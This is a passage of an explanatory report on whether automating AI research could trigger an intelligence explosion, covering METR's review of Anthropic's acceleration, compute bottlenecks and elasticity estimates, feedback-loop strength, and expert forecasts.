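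METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for overlooking this possibility.

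In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met it, because METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was the main cause.

The condition about the cause is fairly easy to satisfy. It requires only that AI is a plausible explanation, so Anthropic could meet it even if METR's figure of 80 percent is much too high. The condition about speed is more open to dispute. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow for part of METR's comparison period, the policy's baseline would be higher than METR's and the acceleration smaller. Nostalgebraist's explanation could raise the baseline further. If a human-made method had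 produced a faster pace by late 2025, before AI contributed much, Anthropic might have to double that pace to reach the threshold.

The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on such tasks greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam used ECI scores to predict the length of tasks that models could complete with 80 percent reliability. The predicted length was 33 times that shown in OpenAI's data on internal work, and 41 times that shown in Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than a projection from METR's chart implies. These data do not come from Anthropic, but they are a reason to doubt that a doubling on AECI means a doubling in overall capabilities.

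For forecasting, the cause of the acceleration matters more than exactly when Anthropic crosses the threshold. If reinforcement learning drove the acceleration, progress should level off or slow as labs exhaust the easy gains. If AI assistance drove it, each better model could speed up research further.

### The withheld data that would help most

Anthropic already has much of the information needed to compare these explanations. The most useful would be monthly figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately. If nostalgebraist is right, that growth should have sped up mainly in reinforcement learning, starting when Anthropic expanded it. If AI was helping research more generally, growth should have sped up in pretraining too. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them, and its assessment gives no separate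 figures for the stages of training.

Figures for the compute used on each model would show whether Mythos took an unusually large amount, and how the share used for reinforcement learning changed. Outsiders could then compare these figures, along with monthly counts of researchers and experimental compute, with the dates on which employees gained access to each new model. If research repeatedly sped up soon after employees got a better model, while staff and chips grew at their usual rate, the case that AI caused the acceleration would be much stronger.

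Naam calls on Anthropic to release more of its data, as OpenAI has begun to do. The company could publish relative changes without revealing its methods or the absolute size of its training runs. For example, it could report that pretraining efficiency grew 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as in the year before. Even these figures might show competitors which kind of research is working. Full disclosure might not end the disagreement, since METR reports that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain after seeing the evidence.

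## Whether research can speed up while computing power stays fixed

AI could soon give laboratories far more research labor than they could hire. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once models reach expert level, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if such models cost about as much to run as current ones. Leading companies now employ thousands. But the AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips to test their ideas. Software progress could accelerate by itself if they can learn enough from the experiments those chips allow, but it will still depend on outside inputs if they spend most of their time waiting for chips.

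### How well labor can replace compute

Suppose a bakery develops recipes with ten bakers and ten ovens, then hires 990 more bakers. If the only way to improve a recipe is to bake it, most of the new bakers will be waiting for an oven. They will help much more if they can study the chemistry of dough, or work out in advance which recipes aren't worth baking.

Kwa used the elasticity of substitution, σ, to compare code with other work. It also applies to research labor and experimental compute, where it is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. When researchers' relative cost rises by 10 percent, a laboratory will use about 21 percent more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5 percent more if σ is 0.5.

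Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard economic formula:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is research labor from people and AI, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Suppose K and L both start at 1, γ is 0.5, and AI raises L to 100 while K stays at 1.

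If σ is 2, the formula takes the square root of each input, averages the two and squares the result. The roots are 1 and 10, their average is 5.5, and research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the formula averages the reciprocals, 1 and 0.01, and takes the reciprocal of the result. Research effort rises only 1.98-fold, and even a million times as much labor would not quite double it.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
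|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. With a σ of 0.83, for example, raising γ from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

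Progress continues at the ceiling, but it slows down if ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, an explosion with fixed computing power would require ideas to get easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too. With σ above 1, an explosion requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) has to exceed 1, so r must be higher than in the previous case.

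### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff counts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute for 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do, and that AI itself did no research before 2025.

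The first version of the model measures compute in operations and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labor is a good substitute for compute. The second version counts how many experiments the laboratory could run on models close in size to its largest, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

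The same set of records can support both answers. Suppose the price of a computing operation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much experimental compute per researcher. Use rose a hundredfold when the price relative to labor fell tenfold, so σ is 2. But suppose the laboratory's final training runs also grew 100-fold over the same period. An experiment near that size now takes 100 times as many operations at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, which means the tenfold rise in price did not lead it to replace any of them with labor, so σ is 0.

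The second estimate rests on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because with γ at 0.5, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the current research effort. A laboratory could speed up a great deal before reaching it.

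Which of the two versions is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year, while training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. By this measure, experiments did have to grow, but more slowly than final training runs, which puts the truth somewhere between the two versions.

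But the average may not reflect the most important cases. Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and validate. This fits the evidence that the biggest historical gains in efficiency depended on scale.

### Where laboratories use their compute

Laboratories spend far more compute on finding out what works than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. News reports gave OpenAI's spending on "training" and "research" separately, but outsiders did not know how the company distinguished them, so Epoch AI combined them into a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final run for each released model.

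Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Company | Research and development compute, over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

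The estimate for MiniMax is especially uncertain, because about 40 percent of its final training cost comes from a single video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Besides experiments, the rest of the spending in each row includes generating artificial training data and training models that the company never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computing operations is probably lower than their share of spending.

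Anthropic's listing documents show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Those figures do not separate experiments from final training runs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its research compute during one week in July. AI systems that do research need chips too, so with a fixed supply, running more of them would leave fewer chips for their experiments.

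Heavy spending on experiments shows that laboratories find them valuable at current prices, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if expert labor became almost free. A company with a few thousand expensive researchers has good reason to let them run a test instead of spending a week working out whether they need it.

No leading laboratory has had to work with a fixed supply of chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That forecast is about a company whose chip supply is growing quickly, so it is little evidence of what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

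Growth in compute may also account for some of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments. In Redwood Research's equation, which Tadepalli uses, quadrupling labor alone makes research 2.1 times as fast, but quadrupling experimental compute as well makes it four times as fast. Allowing for the growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80 percent. AI may well have prompted the chip purchases, but a laboratory with fixed compute would not have had the acceleration that came from them.

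### Correcting the returns to research

Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r because past progress came while computing power was growing. Chan and colleagues also expect r to be lower with fixed computing power than the historical data suggest.

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated how much fixed compute reduces the returns to research effort. Using publication records to measure that effort, they got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI, which would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They then accounted for compute, assuming a σ of 1. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, and after some adjustments they put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. In a competitive market that share equals γ, so r × (1−γ) is only a third of r, or between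 0.4 and 0.6.

Accounting for the compute that experiments need can turn a predicted acceleration into a slowdown. Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the two exponents in Jones's equation are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate of efficiency by about 31 percent if experiments needed no compute. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the effective λ is only 0.47, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 31 percent.

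Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that counts compute as an input from the start. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold. Language models became about three times as efficient each year, which makes r about 0.96. If compute stays fixed, r falls to about 0.3.

These corrections depend on compute's share of spending, which is a guess. The highest estimate, 1.9, would stay above 1 after correction if researchers' share were more than about 53 percent, and Redwood Research uses 55 percent in its equation. Ho and Whitfill also think they may have underestimated r, because laboratories borrow ideas from universities, where staff and compute have grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth in research effort and so raise r. But if σ is below 1, no value of r leads to an explosion as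 long as ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against a strict bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of σ from other industries usually fall between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would limit the speedup from unlimited AI labor to between twofold and a hundredfold. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many powers of ten. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the estimate of 2.58 that supports his case.

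The figures from other industries also describe hiring more workers of the same kind, while AI systems that do research could become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that everyone at their company was as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better judgment can make up for some missing compute.

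Davidson lists several ways in which abundant labor could stretch a fixed supply of chips:

- *Smaller experiments.* Researchers could test an idea on small models and predict how it would work in large ones.
- *Better choices.* Stronger researchers waste fewer runs. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already needed less than half as much chip time as the best human experts to match their results.
- *Stopping early.* Suppose that 80 of every 100 experiments fail, and a careful observer can tell after a tenth of the run. Stopping those 80 would let the laboratory run about 3.6 times as many experiments on the same chips.
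- *Work that needs few experiments.* AI engineers could make existing code faster, or build better tools around models that are already trained.

A laboratory can make most of these gains only once. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts large experiments, a laboratory that learns to predict from runs a thousandth of the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. If the largest models then keep growing, each experiment needs more computing power, and a fixed improvement in prediction does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small runs.

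Davidson also replies that the algorithms AI discovers reduce the computing power experiments need. If a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labor and experiments would then both grow during a software explosion, even with a fixed number of chips. This does not happen in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the same algorithms also make the laboratory's largest models more capable, and experiments on models that keep pace with them need as much computing power as before.

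Davidson argues that history contradicts the second version. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near the largest size. If those experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because the number of researchers was rising and the total compute available for smaller experiments rose every year. Some of the measured progress may also have come from old ideas that became more valuable at larger scale.

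Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Across that range, a hundredfold rise in labor speeds up research six- to tenfold (see the first rows of the table above), so the exact value matters little at first. With unlimited labor, the speedup is capped at 32-fold if σ is about 0.83 and has no cap if σ is 1. Davidson therefore expects compute to hold back an explosion mainly in its later stages, and puts the chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware at 10 to 40 percent. The speedup figures assume equal weights on labor and compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, the cap at the lower value of σ would be 7.6-fold, and compute would start to matter much sooner.

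Many models of an intelligence explosion omit this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, treats compute only as a way to run AI researchers and leaves its role in experiments to future work.

### Experiments on the bottleneck itself

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to measure σ.

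The budgets would have to differ by a lot. With equal weights, doubling a team's AI labor on fixed compute raises research effort by 46 percent if σ is 2 and by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, and a trial could easily miss a difference that small. Cutting compute to a tenth would be more revealing, because a team would keep 43 percent of its output if σ is 2 but only 18 percent if σ is 0.5. It would also free up chips for other teams.

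A second kind of experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, laboratories can rely on small runs, and compute is less of a constraint. Only a few companies can afford the large runs. Those companies already make this comparison whenever they scale up a new method, so they could answer much of the question by publishing old results.

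No laboratory appears to have published a randomized trial of compute budgets. Of the experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed, the furthest along tests how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han have run it on small models. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending. The same month, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories disclose how they allocate compute.

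A well-designed trial could still underestimate how far labor can replace compute if it ended too soon. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods, and Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. A team that lost most of its chips would at first just run fewer of its usual experiments. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work within days or weeks, so a trial would need to last long enough to show whether output recovers.

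## How strong the feedback must be, and how long it could last

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort that finds better algorithms. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of this loop at a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even if the loop crossed that threshold, it might stay above it only for a while.

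### The condition in three parts

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities, one for each step of the loop:

loop gain = response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability × returns to research

If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when outside inputs are held fixed. The returns to research equal λ/β in Jones's equation, so the formula already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

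They use a value of 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, which means that the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles. They calculate the returns to research by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research effort. Both are about threefold a year, so the result is 1, which means that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles or efficiency growth slows.

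The 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, raising it by about 15 percent per point. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

Nobody has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported in the spring, their productivity has risen by about 9 percent per point.

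At that rate, a doubling of efficiency brings only 48 percent more research effort, and the loop gain is about 0.56. Such feedback amplifies growth in the outside inputs but cannot replace it. For the loop gain to reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive.

### How far each number could be wrong

The returns to research depend on how fast efficiency grows, and estimates of that differ widely. The next table keeps the growth in research effort at threefold a year:

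| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42 percent |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | The whole training process | 2.1 | 7 percent |

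If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a response of 9 percent per point is already above the threshold. But Ho's figure includes post-training, where laboratories have been adding money, data and compute very quickly. If research effort there grew faster than threefold a year, returns would be below 2.1.

AI may also have made total research effort grow more than threefold. Suppose a laboratory spends 5 percent of its research budget on AI researchers and gives them 100 times as much compute within six months. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of spending, so by their method research effort grows 37 percent faster than before. If efficiency grows no faster, the estimated returns fall from 1 to about 0.7.

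The response of research effort to capability is the least certain of the three numbers. Employees reported the fourfold gain, which describes labor alone. Under Redwood Research's equation, that gain raises research output only 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in labor gives 3 percent per point under the same equation.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate this response from spending, multiplying AI researchers' share of the research budget by the value of making each of them more capable. Data from 2023 imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. At 35 percent, a laboratory would reach the threshold only if it spent about half of its research budget on AI researchers, while at 16 percent even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

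AI researchers used an estimated 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one July week. If they took the same share of its whole research budget, the response would be at most about 4 percent per point. This method assumes that laboratories already divide their money in the best way, which is doubtful when their use of AI is changing so quickly. The data on AI's value are also old.

How much capability rises with efficiency is the best measured of the three, but the figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of extra training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. If some of those algorithms work well only in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will gain fewer than 4.5 points per doubling. If it gained 3 points, for example, each point would have to raise research effort by about 23 percent.

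The formula leaves out a loop that could add to the total. AI systems may find ways to run models with less compute, so that the same chips can run more automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak for now, because in METR's training-speed test agents stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup.

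### What the evidence since September changes

Most of the newer evidence would raise estimates of how strongly research effort responds to capability. METR concluded in November that AI caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. If so, Cotra estimates that research labor may have had to become about ten times as productive. Anthropic's index rose about 29 points in a year. If those points are comparable to ECI points, a tenfold gain over that year is about 8 percent per ECI point.

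That is close to the September estimate, but it depends heavily on when the gain came. METR thinks AI became the main cause only after the acceleration had begun. If nearly all of the tenfold gain came in the second half of the year, over about 15 points, the response was 16 percent per point, just above the threshold. Both figures treat labor as the whole of research effort, so the true response is probably lower.

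Reports from the laboratories also suggest that the response is rising. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Among OpenAI researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their daily use of coding agents about sevenfold over the summer. Both figures measure use, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI adds to research.

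The TasteVal results from October support the same conclusion, because a model that needs less chip time for its experiments eases the shortage of compute. Tadepalli's argument that extra chips caused more than half of Anthropic's acceleration counts against it, as do the poor grades that AI agents received for open-ended research.

The rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues found in November is weaker evidence. Laboratories are gaining points faster, but the loop gain depends on how much each point adds to research effort, and each point may still add as little as before.

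The newer evidence does not clearly change the estimate of the returns to research. Anthropic's efficiency has probably been growing faster, but so has its research effort, and the returns depend on the ratio of the two growth rates. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which is a weak sign that the ratio has not fallen. Dividing one growth rate by the other is also reliable only while efficiency grows fairly steadily, which is not the case for a company whose pace has just doubled. Nothing published since September gives a reason to change the figure of 6.5.

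### Why crossing the threshold might not last

The loop gain can rise or fall as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82 percent. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5 units, a gain of only 9 percent. The acceleration stops unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

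A process can also run out of room for improvement. Engineers write low-level code called kernels to run a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several powers of ten and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as reducing the cost of running a model. Designing a new type of model is harder to automate because each test is expensive. The easy gains may therefore come early, and the resulting burst of progress would be weak evidence of how fast progress will be in later years.

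The gains could also be limited to certain abilities. The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at law, management or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that feed the loop "narrow" and the ones that matter for the wider economy "broad". If better algorithms add less and less to broad abilities, narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones do not.

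Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 10 percent less time than the last but adds 20 percent less to broad ability. Algorithms improve faster and faster, yet the yearly gain in broad ability falls by about 11 percent with each doubling. A shortage of data about messy, practical work could cause this decline in gains.

Mathematics is an example of how uneven AI progress can be. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, but Toby Ord, in a comment Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas a laboratory mainly wants a training method that works, and can test whether a method does.

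Narrow progress could also quickly lead to broad progress. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Nobody knows how likely this is, so a narrow acceleration would be important but inconclusive evidence about the future.

### How long one round of the loop takes

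The three-part condition does not include how long each round of the loop takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It is the time between one improvement in AI and the further improvement it helps to produce.

Ord illustrates its importance with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. As in Yudkowsky's calculation, AI systems design the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

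Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers still have to build and test the machines:

| Number of doublings | Time needed without a minimum | Time needed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes less than 4 years | 7.75 years |

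With the minimum, progress speeds up for almost four years and then settles at a doubling every three months. Computers then become 16 times as fast each year, but this growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

Any minimum, however short, has this effect for the same reason that a fixed delay does. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round adds a larger percentage than the last. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. Efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after the fifth round it is above 3 million. In a model where improvements feed back instantly, the same rule gives infinite efficiency in finite time.

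Conversely, even small improvements can produce infinite growth if the rounds shorten fast enough. Adding the same fixed amount every round is enough when each round takes half as long as the last. Infinite growth therefore depends mainly on how short the rounds can get.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between successive improvements could shrink toward zero. Developing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so gains from improving them alone would soon run out.

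Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases. It would be exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. It would become faster than exponential as AI shortens each round, then exponential again at a much higher rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Finally, it would level off as AI approaches some limit. In that case, a loop gain above 1 would describe the period of transition from human speed to machine speed.

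Ord shows that infinite growth depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a few years can confirm it or rule it out. If a laboratory's monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 and then to 30, progress would be faster than exponential but not necessarily heading for infinity. AI could still cause upheaval without infinite growth. If it only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

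### When research gets harder

Ord's argument concerns the time each round takes. Burtsev adds the growing difficulty of research to a model with delays, and finds that a period above the threshold can end by itself. The model uses a "reproduction number", which works like the loop gain:

reproduction number = share of AI's help that reaches the next model × potential help from better AI ÷ rate at which research gets harder

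The name comes from the study of epidemics. Above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next round.

In Burtsev's examples, capability is 0 today and cannot exceed 1 with current research methods. At first, only half of AI's potential help reaches the next model, because people have to check and integrate the work. That share rises as AI improves, but research gets harder as capability approaches the limit. When the potential help is set to 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes 1 when capability reaches about 0.11, peaks at 1.06, and falls below 1 again when capability reaches about 0.30.

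The next table compares three settings with a model without feedback. General human-like ability is 0.5 on the scale, and superintelligence is 0.8. The last column shows the shortest time a small extra improvement could take to double at the peak, assuming a half-year delay per round.

| Potential help from AI | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-like ability | Years to superintelligence | Shortest doubling time |
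|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 | None |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 6 years |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 5.6 months |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 2.5 months |

With the setting of 3, the reproduction number falls below 1 well before AI reaches human-like ability, yet superintelligence arrives about 71 years sooner than without feedback. A brief and barely visible period of self-amplification can have large effects later because the progress made while the number is above 1 remains after the feedback weakens.

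The settings are illustrative, and the limit of 1 applies only to one set of research methods. A major discovery could raise that limit, push the reproduction number back above 1 and start another period of acceleration. Progress might therefore come in several bursts with slower years in between.

A shortage of chips could also delay the results without weakening the feedback. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-like ability, and the available compute grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If AI reaches human-like ability when there is twice as much compute as that level needs, it takes almost 16 more years to build enough for superintelligence. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would take a little over three years.

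### Forecasts and the feedback they assume

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that the pace at one company had already doubled. Later forecasts mostly concern more dramatic events and rest on different assumptions about the feedback loop.

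In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave about a 60 percent chance in May 2026 that a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30 percent chance for 2027. He assumes that AI advances mainly through engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. In a test of such work, adapting small models to new tasks, the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 percent and human teams scored 51 percent.

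Clark was less sure that AI could supply the occasional original idea, so the forecast for 2027 is lower. If automation has not happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency. The forecast does not imply a particular loop gain, because a model could train its successor even if each generation improved by less than the last.

On November 13, 2026, Patel made a stronger forecast that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and could plausibly do so in 2027. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The forecast depends on there being many discoveries in AI research that a persistent system could make by combining known ideas. For instance, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

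Patel assumes that narrow ability is enough to drive the feedback loop, and that broad ability will follow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity in ordinary jobs. If better algorithms did not fix this weakness, AI research could speed up without producing AI that is expert in every field.

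In the same month, Cotra forecast that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires each gain in research speed to bring further gains at least as large, in rounds short enough to fit into a year. If the further gains are smaller (a loop gain below 1), the pace could double and then stay at its new level while outside inputs kept growing.

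The disagreement about the loop itself is clearest between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports their forecasts from November 27. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

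Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate greatly afterward. He also expects faster research to overcome current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data. This forecast assumes that returns to research stay high when chips are scarce, and that AI can remove the shortage of data by itself.

Erdil doubts that AI could keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and of data from outside AI, and sees too little evidence to be confident that such a loop would continue through many powers of ten before fading. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Erdil expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades, so this forecast has also moved much closer.

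Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at both would show that AI was quickly gaining broad abilities, even if the software loop was still too weak to sustain itself.
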